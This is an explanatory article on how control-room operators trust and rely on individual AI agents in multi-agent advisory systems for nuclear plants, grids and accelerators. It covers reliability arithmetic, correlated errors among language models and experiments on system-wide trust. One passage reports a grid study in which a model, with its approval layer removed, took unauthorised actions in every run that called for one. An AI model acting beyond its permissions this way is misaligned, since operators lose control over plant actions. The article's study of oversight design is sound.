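# Trust in individual AI agents in multi-agent control-room advisory systems, and reliance that does not match their reliability

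## What is a multi-agent advisory system, and what is agent-specific trust?

In a control room, a small crew supervises a nuclear plant, a power grid or a particle accelerator, mostly through screens, alarms and written procedures. Engineers now propose multi-agent advisory systems for these rooms, in which several AI agents advise the crew, each with its own job. Suppose a feedwater pump at a nuclear plant trips and a dozen alarms come up within a minute. The alarm agent lists them by time, with low suction pressure at the pump first. The procedure agent brings up the procedure for a lost feedwater pump and marks a caution about starting the standby pump. The operator works from the alarm list straight away, but she closes the procedure agent's message and picks a procedure herself because that agent twice gave her an outdated revision last week.

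She may be right to do so. If the procedure agent often picks the wrong document, checking its answer takes time she does not have. If the two bad answers came from an index that someone has since repaired, she has dismissed a caution she needed. Her distrust is the same in both cases, so only the agent's record can distinguish them. Trusting some agents more than others helps an operator when those agents are more reliable, and otherwise does harm.

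### What an advisory tool may do

Operators already have more information than they can comfortably read. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, runs more than 200 systems on the UNICOS control framework, whose screens show equipment as small symbols. Tam (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Operator Assistance for UNICOS Applications*, explains that a symbol often stands for a single signal rather than a whole device. An operator looking for the cause of an alarm must therefore inspect the symbols above and below it in a hierarchy, one by one, and look up the less common markings in the documentation. The Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in Berkeley that supplies X-ray beams to experiments, has more than 230,000 control-system variables. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, report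 that any interruption of its beam sets dozens of experiments back by half an hour or more.

An advisory tool reads such material for the operator. It may query plant signals, retrieve procedures, summarise information and recommend actions, while the operator keeps the authority to act. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) considers the most defensible starting point in many safety-critical settings to be giving agents read-only access and leaving commands to people.

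Some tools allow more than reading, and software outside the language model (the text-producing kind of AI behind chatbots) must then enforce the limit. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested this on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. They placed a layer of ordinary software between the model and its tools to block any action with side effects until the operator approved it. In 1,416 benchmark runs with four models, no such action was carried out without approval. When they removed the layer, the same model acted without authorisation in all 45 runs that required it.

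A read-only limit stops an agent from acting on the plant directly. Its mistakes can still affect the plant if an operator follows wrong advice, or does not check for a problem because the agent gave no warning. The operator's judgement of each agent is therefore one of the safeguards in an advisory tool.

### How several agents share the work

Hildebrandt, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, wrote his paper with nuclear operation in mind. He imagines "workrooms", similar to chat channels, in which the crew and several agents exchange messages while the plant keeps changing. Each agent is a language model with written instructions for its role, a set of permitted tools, and a limited context, which is the text the model receives each time the software calls it. If an alarm arrives while the model is writing an answer, that answer does not account for it. Two agents may also work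 from different summaries of the same events. Agents can therefore differ in reliability even when they all use the same model.

The roles themselves are narrow. Hildebrandt describes them as obligations with a scope, not as personalities, and pairs each contribution with a boundary.

| Agent | What it contributes | Where its role stops |
|---|---|---|
| Operations coordinator | Keeps the overall picture, asks the specialists for evidence, prepares short briefings | Gives no plant commands; does not present an open disagreement between agents as agreement |
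| Alarm monitor | Tracks active, changed and unacknowledged alarms, with times | Does not diagnose causes, or infer where the crew is in a procedure, without explicit evidence |
| Procedure agent | Finds the relevant sections, entry conditions, cautions and decision points | Does not claim that a condition holds unless current plant data show it |
| Conversation listener | Summarises the crew's talk: commitments, questions, open doubts | Does not treat informal remarks as fact until someone confirms them |
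| Adversarial reviewer | Challenges unsupported claims, old readings and hasty conclusions | Does not take over the discussion or raise alarm without evidence |

On Hildebrandt's account, an alarm agent has authority about the alarm query it has just run, but not about why the plant is behaving abnormally. A procedure agent has authority about the text it retrieved, but not about whether the plant meets the entry conditions, unless something has checked the signals. He warns that once an agent proves useful, the crew and the other agents may start to treat it as an authority outside its scope, which he calls authority drift. The operator in the night-shift case could be right to trust the alarm agent's list but wrong to trust its guess about the cause.

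A single general assistant is easier to supervise than several agents because it has one voice and one stream of answers, though too much material can overload it and hide its blind spots. Hildebrandt recommends the multi-agent design only where the work can really be divided, for example into parallel streams of information that need monitoring for hours. He also proposes rules for which agent speaks when. All of this is a design proposal derived from research on conversation, teamwork and automation. He lists tests that a developer should run with operators but reports no operator data of his own.

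### What exists in 2025 and 2026

Hildebrandt observes that most practical deployments still use a single assistant, or a hidden arrangement in which one agent takes the question and passes parts of it to others. The systems engineers have described over the past two years fit this description fairly well.

Few tools have reached working control rooms. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster give the example of GridOptions, an AI decision-support tool at the transmission operator TenneT. They characterise such tools as one-way assistance, which supplies context and recommendations without any real exchange, and they do not describe GridOptions as multi-agent. The nearest example of a multi-agent tool in a working control room is the Accelerator Assistant at the Advanced Light Source, which Hellert and colleagues call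 the first deployment of a multi-agent language-model system in a production synchrotron. Staff can open its web interface at every control-room station. In the demonstration, one typed request led the system to search three days of archived data, write a script, move a set of magnets through 30 positions and back, and plot the beam size. Preparation took minutes instead of several hours. The system asks for the operator's approval before it writes anything to the controls, but it goes beyond advice because it then moves the hardware itself.

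Tam's prototype assistant for UNICOS stays closer to giving advice. A supervisor agent passes each question to one of three worker agents, which explain symbols, look for the root cause of a fault, or trace the code that animates a symbol (for maintenance staff). The operator types every question into the same chat window. Tam demonstrates each function on a single example. In one, the assistant correctly explained all three markings on a symbol, according to the official documentation. In another, it read a live status code and attributed a fault to a communication problem. The three successful examples show that the functions work, but each worker's error rate remains unknown.

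Nuclear engineers also have a multi-agent prototype, *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026). It combines an agent that maps procedures onto the control-room displays, an agent that simulates the operator's workload and likely confusions, and an agent that estimates the probability of human error. Their outputs feed into a "safety gate", which requires human approval when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Xiao and colleagues tried the system on a high-fidelity reactor simulator. For power grids, *Grid-Agent* (2025) uses several agents to clear violations of network limits, and was tested on standard model networks. Other prototypes that may look similar have only one agent. Mylonas and colleagues use one model that selects tools, and *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one GPT-4o assistant, which read 31 measurements and traced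 a lack of power output to fully inserted control rods.

The other systems are not yet in routine use. Picault and Goubet (2026), of the French grid operator RTE, use *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* to discuss principles for multi-agent workflows under human supervision. So far they have built only an interface between AI agents and RTE's simulation software. *Governing the Transition to Action* proposes an agent architecture for a simulated air traffic control environment and includes coherence between agents among its ten requirements. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) discusses how to turn demonstrations at these facilities into routine practice.

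So the operator of the UNICOS prototype uses several agents through one window, and the operator of NuHF-Claw receives their output as one combined suggestion. Separately named agents that each send messages to the crew, as in Hildebrandt's workroom, remain a proposal. An operator can form separate judgements even with a single window. She may learn, for example, that the UNICOS assistant is good at decoding symbols but bad at finding causes. Her trust would then depend on the type of question rather than on which agent answered it, and she could not always tell which component had failed.

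### Trust, reliance and reliability

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the same definition.

Reliance is behaviour. An operator relies on an agent when she follows its advice, and also when she leaves a matter unchecked because the agent has not flagged it. An agent's reliability is the share of cases of a stated kind in which its advice is correct. The kind must be stated because reliability can differ between tasks. A procedure agent might find the right document 95 times in 100 but judge correctly whether the procedure's entry conditions hold only 60 times in 100, so a single figure for the agent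 would be misleading. An alarm agent can err by giving a false alarm when there is no fault or by missing a real fault.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using an older model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Circumstances often keep operators from acting on their level of trust. An operator may fully trust the procedure agent but act from memory because a fast transient leaves her no time to read. Another may distrust the alarm agent but follow its list because she is handling two other faults and cannot compile her own. The second choice can be reasonable, since the National Academies point out that a person can sensibly rely on an AI system that does a task worse than she would if this frees her attention for something more important. A log of accepted advice is therefore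 poor evidence of how much operators trust an agent, and their answers to a trust questionnaire do not reliably predict what they will do.

Lee and See distinguish two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when it is not reliable enough to justify it. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. An operator using a tool with several agents can make both errors within the same minute.

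### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot trust in automation on a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's level of trust on the vertical axis. Calibration is the match between trust and capability, shown by the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

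Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or moment. When functional specificity is high, an operator's trust reflects what each function or component can do; when it is low, trust reflects the system as a whole. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows moment-to-moment changes, such as a sensor failure that leaves the alarm agent with bad data until noon.

A person needs information to form trust at any of these levels, and Lee and See sort that information into three kinds: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add that highly specific trust may require specific information at each level of detail. This is a lot to ask of an operator with five agents, who would need to know each agent's record, where it gets its data and what its designers meant it for.

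Agent-specific trust is trust that an operator holds separately for each agent. Older work on automated aids calls it component-specific trust. Its opposite is system-wide trust, a single level of trust for all the agents, and experiments on simpler aids have tested which of the two people tend towards. Lee and See's framework accommodates both, but it predates language-model agents, and later theory has not filled the gap. The National Academies present a model of trust that covers only one person and one automated agent. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 human-factors papers and concluded that nobody had yet studied the particular risks of nuclear operation in connection with trust in language models.

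### Three mismatches

With two agents, the question is whether the difference in the operator's trust matches the difference in the agents' reliability. In the invented example below, an alarm agent is right in 90 per cent of the cases at hand and a procedure agent in 70 per cent. The example assumes that the operator's trust could be expressed on the same scale.

| Pattern | Trust in alarm agent (reliability 90) | Trust in procedure agent (reliability 70) | Difference in trust (difference in reliability: 20) |
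|---|---|---|---|
| Trust follows reliability | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Too little difference | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Too much difference | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| Difference in the wrong direction | 70 | 90 | −20 |

If an operator's trust differs too little between agents, she relies on the procedure agent more than its record warrants and double-checks the alarm agent more than she needs to. This is poor resolution, and full system-wide trust is its extreme form. Poor resolution can arise through spillover, when one agent's behaviour changes the operator's trust in another.

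Too much difference means that the operator ranks the agents correctly but exaggerates the gap between them. In the table, she almost completely dismisses an agent that is right seven times in ten, as the operator on the night shift may have done after two bad answers. Any lasting gap in trust between two equally reliable agents also counts as too much difference.

Trusting the less reliable agent more is the worst of the three mismatches when the agents disagree, because the operator will then tend to side with the agent that is more often wrong. The size of a mismatch is hard to establish in practice because operators don't rate their trust as a percentage of correct answers. The direction is easier to establish if someone has measured each agent's reliability on the same kind of case.

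Measuring calibration alone would miss some of these errors. An operator who trusts the agents at 70 and 50 has the difference right but undervalues both. The operator who sees too little difference between the agents and the one who ranks them in the wrong order both have an average trust of 80, which matches the agents' average reliability. If either were asked how far she trusts the tool as a whole, her answer would look perfectly calibrated.

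## When should an operator trust one agent more than another?

Suppose again that the alarm agent is right in 90 per cent of cases and the procedure agent in 70 per cent, and that the operator knows this. She still has to decide what to do with each answer. It would be a mistake to match her reliance to their records by following the alarm agent nine times in ten and the procedure agent seven times in ten, and the reason gives a standard for judging selective reliance. The standard rests on arithmetic with invented figures, and most of the relevant measurements come from language models that answered test questions or worked through simulated procedures without an operator.

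### Following advice every time or not at all

Suppose an operator is right in 80 per cent of cases when she works alone, the alarm agent is right in 90 per cent and the procedure agent in 70 per cent, and she cannot tell from a particular case whether an agent is right. If she matches her reliance to the alarm agent's record, following it in nine cases out of ten, chosen at random, and using her own judgement in the tenth, she is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89 per cent of cases, one percentage point below what she would achieve by always following it. If she matches her reliance to the procedure agent's record in the same way, she is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 73 per cent, seven points below what she would achieve by ignoring it. Her best policy is to follow the alarm agent every time and never to follow the procedure agent alone.

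Trust can come in degrees, but under these conditions an operator should accept all of an agent's advice if the agent is better than her alternative, and none of it if the agent is worse. For example, if her alternative's reliability is between 79 and 81 per cent, she should trust a 79 per cent reliable agent almost as much as an 81 per cent reliable one, but accept only the second agent's advice. An operator who accepts everything from one agent and nothing from another may therefore have excellent calibration and resolution, and we cannot conclude otherwise from her acceptance rates alone.

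Much recent research uses a stricter standard. A common definition is that people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice, 20 of which used novices. Raees and Papangelis consider someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system to be merely complying. By that measure, the operator who always follows the alarm agent over-relies in one case out of ten. The definition describes the ideal result well, but it requires her to catch errors that nothing in front of her reveals. It is fairer to ask whether another policy, using the information she had, would have done better.

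Operators usually know something about the case, so they can often do better than by following an agent at a fixed rate. Suppose a sensor fails in 15 per cent of cases and the display shows the failure. The alarm agent is right in only 60 per cent of those cases and about 95 per cent of the others, which averages about 90 per cent. If the operator uses her own judgement when the sensor is down (and is right 80 per cent of the time, as before) and follows the agent otherwise, she is right in about 93 per cent of all cases. Following the agent at a fixed rate would make her right in at most about 90 per cent.

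An agent's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three agents judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They were right 63 per cent of the time when they reported confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, but about 58 per cent of the time when they reported 0.9 or more. An operator who accepted the confident answers and overrode the hesitant ones would have favoured the less accurate group.

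An operator who always follows the better agent no longer contributes anything to the decision. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) measure a person's contribution as the uncertainty about her action that remains once the system's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about her action. The result is zero when the output alone determines what she does. In their two laboratory experiments with a simple classification aid, participants who were poor at the task relied on a better system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. The reason to keep an operator in the decision is that she can have information the agent lacks or ignores, such as that a sensor has failed. Without such information, her interventions only lower the number of right decisions.

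### When two agents answer the same question

Agents with different jobs can still have real disagreements. In Hildebrandt's example, a procedure discussion relies on a pump being available, while an alarm discussion has established that it is not. Suppose for the moment that both agents answer whether the pump is available, that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that each agent errs equally often in either direction. How much the operator can learn from their agreement or disagreement depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same cases.

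| Out of 100 cases | Errors are independent | Procedure agent errs whenever alarm agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 70 |
| Only the alarm agent right | 27 | 20 |
| Only the procedure agent right | 7 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| When they agree, the answer is right in | 63 of 66 (95%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| When they disagree, the alarm agent is right in | 27 of 34 (79%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

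If the agents' errors are independent, the operator should side with the alarm agent when the two disagree, but with less confidence than usual, because its chance of being right falls from 90 per cent to about 79. Agreement raises it to about 95 per cent. The last column reverses both effects because the alarm agent is wrong only when the procedure agent makes the same error. The alarm agent is therefore always right when the two disagree, and less likely to be right than its usual 90 per cent when they agree. The agents' reliabilities are 90 and 70 per cent in both columns, so an operator who knew only those figures could not tell which column applied.

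For independent errors there is a simple rule for combining any number of answers. An agent with reliability *p* is right *p*/(1 − *p*) times as often as it is wrong, so the odds are 9 to 1 for the alarm agent and 7 to 3 for the procedure agent. When they agree, the operator multiplies the odds and gets 21 to 1, or 95 per cent. When they disagree, she divides and gets about 3.9 to 1, or 79 per cent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and each agent then has a weight:

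weight = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The alarm agent's weight is 2.20 and the procedure agent's is 0.85. The operator adds the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this is the best possible rule when the voters' true reliability is known. An operator has only an estimate of each agent's reliability, often from a few cases. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) also states the other condition, that each vote is independent of all the others.

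An agent that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Going from 60 to 61 per cent reliability adds 0.04 to an agent's weight, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, because the second improvement halves the number of errors. It takes three independent agents with 70 per cent reliability, whose combined weight is 2.54, to outvote the alarm agent.

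The operator's own opinion, at 80 per cent reliability, has a weight of 1.39. Added to the procedure agent's 0.85, this makes 2.23, slightly more than the alarm agent's 2.20. So although she should never follow the procedure agent alone, she should choose its answer over the alarm agent's when it independently agrees with her own. The gain is small, since taking the majority of all three opinions makes her right in 90.2 per cent of cases, against 90 per cent for simply following the alarm agent. To get even this gain, she must form her opinion before reading the agents' answers, since otherwise her vote is partly a copy of theirs.

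In a plant, the two answers to a yes-or-no question are rarely equally likely. If the standby pump is available 95 per cent of the time, this prior knowledge has a weight of 2.94, which is more than the alarm agent's. When the agent reports the pump as unavailable, there is still only a 32 per cent chance that it is right. The operator may still need to check, because the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. Suppose that relying on an unavailable pump is nine times as bad as a needless check. Checking is then the better choice whenever the chance that the pump is unavailable exceeds 10 per cent, so she has good reason to act on these reports even though most of them are false. Douer and Meyer apply the same logic through signal detection theory, which treats the operator and the aid as two imperfect detectors. The operator should need less evidence of her own to declare a fault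 after an alarm, and more after silence from a good alarm system.

### When one agent's error is evidence about another

After the alarm agent makes a mistake, the operator should lower her trust in the procedure agent only if the mistake is evidence about the procedure agent's reliability. It is if a component that both agents use may have caused the mistake. This component could be the language model, the feed of plant data, the document index, or the software that writes summaries for all the agents. Each agent also has components of its own, such as its role instructions and the tools that only it can call.

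Suppose the shared layer has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. Each agent errs in 50 per cent of cases if the layer is faulty and in 10 per cent if it is sound, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each agent's expected error rate is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12 per cent. A faulty layer accounts for 2.5 of those 12 percentage points, so if the alarm agent makes a mistake, the probability of a fault rises from 5 per cent to 2.5/12, or about 21 per cent. Although the procedure agent has done nothing, its expected error rate rises from 12 per cent to 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.1, or about 18 per cent.

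| What the operator learns about the alarm agent | Expected error of the procedure agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12% |
| It gave one correct answer | 11% |
| It made one error, cause unknown | 18% |
| It made two errors in a row, cause unknown | 33% |
| It made an error, traced to its private tool | 12% |
| It made an error, traced to the shared layer | 50% |

It is therefore rational, to some extent, for an operator to let one agent's performance affect her trust in another, and to let errors affect it more than correct answers. An error by the alarm agent raises the error she should expect from the procedure agent by six points, while a correct answer lowers it by only one, because she already expected correct answers. An operator who loses trust quickly and regains it slowly is not necessarily being unreasonable.

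In this example the operator is unsure only about the layer, so the alarm agent's error counts against both agents equally. More realistically, the alarm agent could also have a fault of its own. If it uses a private tool that, like the layer, is faulty with a probability of 5 per cent and has the same effect on its error rate, one unexplained error raises the alarm agent's expected error from about 14 to 24 per cent and the procedure agent's from 12 to 17. The operator should then lose trust in both agents, but about twice as much in the one that erred.

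Learning the cause of an error has the largest effect in the table. When the alarm agent gives a wrong answer, the procedure agent's chance of error stays at 12 per cent if the alarm agent's private tool was at fault, but rises to 50 per cent if the shared layer was. An operator who sees only the wrong answer has to settle on a figure in between, which is too high if the fault was private and far too low if it was shared.

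To apply this, the operator needs to know what her agents share. *Epistemic Independence*, a page of the Nuclear AI Wiki compiled from Hildebrandt's reports, lists five ways agents can be separate: the text in their context, their underlying model, their conversation history, when they reason, and the information they receive. Agents can be separate in some of these ways but not others. For example, a procedure agent and an alarm agent that use different tools but the same model will have unrelated errors when a tool fails, but related errors when the model misreads a plant tag.

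### How often language models err together

Most agents in the systems described so far run on the same language model. *Monoculture Collapse*, another page of the wiki, compares this to equipping all of a reactor's redundant safety trains from one manufacturer, so that a single design defect disables them all. It argues that several agents from one model family are no more reliable than one agent, and that random variation between answers, step-by-step reasoning, different retrieved documents, and variants fine-tuned from the same base model do not solve the problem.

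Researchers usually express shared error as a correlation, which is 0 when one model's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 when the errors coincide. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with rough numerical estimates, in which errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, the correlation between its repeated answers almost vanished. So each model has a fixed bias on a given question, plus random noise. Asking the same model again and averaging its answers reduces the noise but not the bias.

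Giving agents different roles does not remove the bias either. The three agents in Ji's experiment all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and received the same evidence. One played the sceptic, one the advocate and one the domain expert. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert. Rewriting the role instructions helped only a little, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version. This experiment is the closest match to an advisory tool with several roles, such as a specialist and a reviewer. However, agents in a control room would not all read the same evidence, which may further reduce the correlation between their errors.

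Running each agent on a different company's model does less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed in their errors slightly more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found correlated errors among newer and stronger models. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better, each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent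 judges would have been.

It is less clear whether two models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and almost no difference on a harder set. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from one provider. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor than the company's name. They used a compression program to measure how much the raw text from 38 models had in common. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer errors on separate tests, though the association was modest. The safest reading is that two different models are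 clearly better than one model used twice, but that choosing them from different companies guarantees little further benefit.

These correlations are large enough to matter for the two agents in the example, where the alarm agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the procedure agent 70 per cent. At a correlation of about 0.33, the procedure agent's agreement adds nothing to the alarm agent's 90 per cent, and at higher correlations it makes the answer slightly less likely to be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. At that level, an answer on which the two agents agree would be right in 89 per cent of cases. An operator who assumed independence would expect 95 per cent, or one error in 22 instead of one in nine.

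Unanimity among many agents is similarly misleading. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between errors. For Kohli's nine models, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9 per cent of cases, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99 per cent. Kohli attributes only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on this set to questions that would be hard for anyone. As Hossain and colleagues point out, the formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right. It also uses correlations averaged over pairs of models, which can hide failures shared by the whole group. All 67 models in Chen's largest comparison missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics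 problems, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations would predict.

Correlated errors also strengthen the case for following the best agent instead of the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while a vote of 15 models answered only 84.3 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not always select it. Adding an agent that is often wrong has little value, even if its errors are largely independent of the others'. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of only 0.07 between the most capable commercial models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six capable ones doubled the number of effective votes, but the mixed group was right slightly less often than the three best models alone.

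A reviewer agent's approval is useful only if the reviewer catches errors that the first agent makes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a procedure in which some agents propose findings and an auditor accepts or rejects them. Replacing the auditor with a larger model or one from another family did not make the verdicts that passed correct more often (77 to 81 per cent in all versions) or more independent of a single judge. The operator should not treat "checked by the reviewer" as a second opinion until someone has measured how many of the first agent's errors the reviewer lets through.

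According to the wiki, advisory tools can acceptably share models because the operator is the truly independent check. Some evidence supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three older models correlated at 0.77 on average, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But an operator is independent only to the extent that she looks at the plant herself. If she relies on the agents' summaries, her understanding of the plant will include the agents' errors.

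None of these tests used plant data, and nearly all of them gave every model the same question. Agents with separate jobs mostly answer different questions, so they may share fewer errors. But they may also read the same faulty signal, which would lead to more shared errors. A developer would have to measure how correlated the agents' errors are on the tool itself, by recording which agents were right and which were wrong about each event.

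### Reliability belongs to a task and a version

All the figures so far have treated an agent's reliability as a single number. If the procedure agent is right 95 per cent of the time on finding documents but only 60 per cent on entry conditions, and the two tasks are equally common, its average is 77.5 per cent. An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time on either task and knows only the average would never follow the agent. She would lose 15 percentage points of accuracy on finding documents, when she could have followed the agent there and relied on her own judgement for entry conditions. For the same reason, she cannot compare two agents by their overall scores unless the scores cover the same kind of case.

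Even on one fixed task, an overall score can hide how an agent fails. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the test closest to nuclear operation. A single agent and a hierarchy of three agents (a leader, a planner and an executor) each attempted a standardised reactor scenario 100 times. The scenario was a trip (an emergency shutdown) followed by a restart, with 26 steps and 66 separate control actions. Completion was 66.12 per cent for the single agent and 78.46 per cent for the hierarchy. By that measure alone, an operator should prefer the hierarchy.

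Records of individual trials make that choice harder, because they show that the two designs fail in different ways. The researchers classified the errors as context overwriting, verification omission or rejection deadlock, and traced them in paired runs of the two designs. Each mechanism in the hierarchy reduced particular failures but introduced others that the single agent never had. An operator who had learned where to check the single agent would therefore check some of the wrong places after switching to the hierarchy, even though the hierarchy completes more of the task. The agents in this test carried out the procedure themselves, so the percentages don't directly measure how often their advice to a crew would be right. The finding about different failures applies more readily to advice, because a crew that checks advice also has to decide where to look.

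Suppose two agents each fail in 20 per cent of cases. When the first fails, it stops and reports that it cannot find the procedure. When the second fails, it gives an answer that looks complete but omits a caution, which the operator may miss unless she reads the procedure herself. She can rely more on the first agent, even though both fail equally often, because she loses only some time and can catch its failures with little effort. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) similarly criticises benchmark scores in general, because an accuracy of 75 per cent doesn't show whether the remaining failures are random, systematic, recoverable or catastrophic.

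Reliability can also change while the agent's name stays the same. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures, the four models whose failures the researchers examined had success rates between 12 and 59 per cent. If the model behind a named agent is replaced, nearly everything the operator has learned about that agent may therefore no longer apply. A larger model is not necessarily more reliable. In the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a small model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, while a model three times its size from the same family judged only 156 correctly, mainly because it declined to decide far more often. Performance can also vary when the model stays the same. In the aircraft test, a model sometimes left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same type of scenario, so one flawless demonstration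 is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in the next emergency.

The operator may not be told of such changes. Hildebrandt warns that an agent which has timed out, or which the software has moved to a smaller model, may still appear in the workroom as an available team member. *Degradation and Recovery*, also from the wiki, considers this sort of failure the hardest to detect, because the agent keeps producing output while its quality declines. The page describes a fallback state in which all agents run on one base model after the others fail. Each agent might then be as reliable as before, and an operator who checked them one at a time would see no difference. But their agreement would be weaker evidence than before the switch, and an error by any one of them should lower her trust in the others more than it would have then.

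## Do operators keep their trust in separate automated aids apart?

In the discussion so far, the operator has known how reliable each agent is. In practice she has to learn this on the job, for several agents at once, and one agent's behaviour may affect how much she trusts the others. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s. Most participants were students, and the aids were simple programs that gave short verdicts on things like gauges or video clips. None of the evidence below comes from people working with language models, and hardly any comes from trained operators.

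People may trust a good aid more than a bad one they use at the same time, which shows they can tell the two apart. They may also trust the good aid less than they would without the bad one, which is called spillover. The same person can show both effects, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating any spillover as proof that people cannot tell aids apart.

### Gauges and drones

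In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a pursuit tracking task (keeping a marker on a moving target). Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice concluded that participants seemed to pool their experience with both aids into one impression of reliability, which they applied to the whole system, rather than following each aid according to its own record.

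The same research group later ran a version with more aids and no second task, and participants still treated the aids largely as a unit. This suggests that the earlier result was not due only to the tracking task, which may have left participants too little attention to judge the two aids separately.

In Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance but did not make them properly selective. The task used four gauges with aids that were right either 70 or 100 per cent of the time, and the rates at which participants agreed with the aids remained largely system-wide. Performance can improve in this way if most of the aids are perfect, because a participant who follows all of them more readily gains more on the good aids than she loses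 on the bad one, even if she still makes little distinction between them.

If an operator pooled her trust, she would rate every aid at the average reliability of the set. With one perfect aid and one that is right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 85 per cent, so she would underrate the good aid and overrate the bad one by 15 points each. With seven perfect aids and the same bad one, the average is about 96 per cent, so she would underrate each good aid by only 4 points but overrate the bad one by 26. These experiments mostly test whether a bad aid lowers trust in good ones, but in a tool with many good agents and one poor one, pooled trust would do most of its harm by making operators trust the poor one too much.

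In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones, each with software that identified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received performance information, the participants became less accurate, checked the software's identifications more often and spent longer on each check. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those were always correct. In a control room, an operator who reacted this way would spend time checking aids that made no errors.

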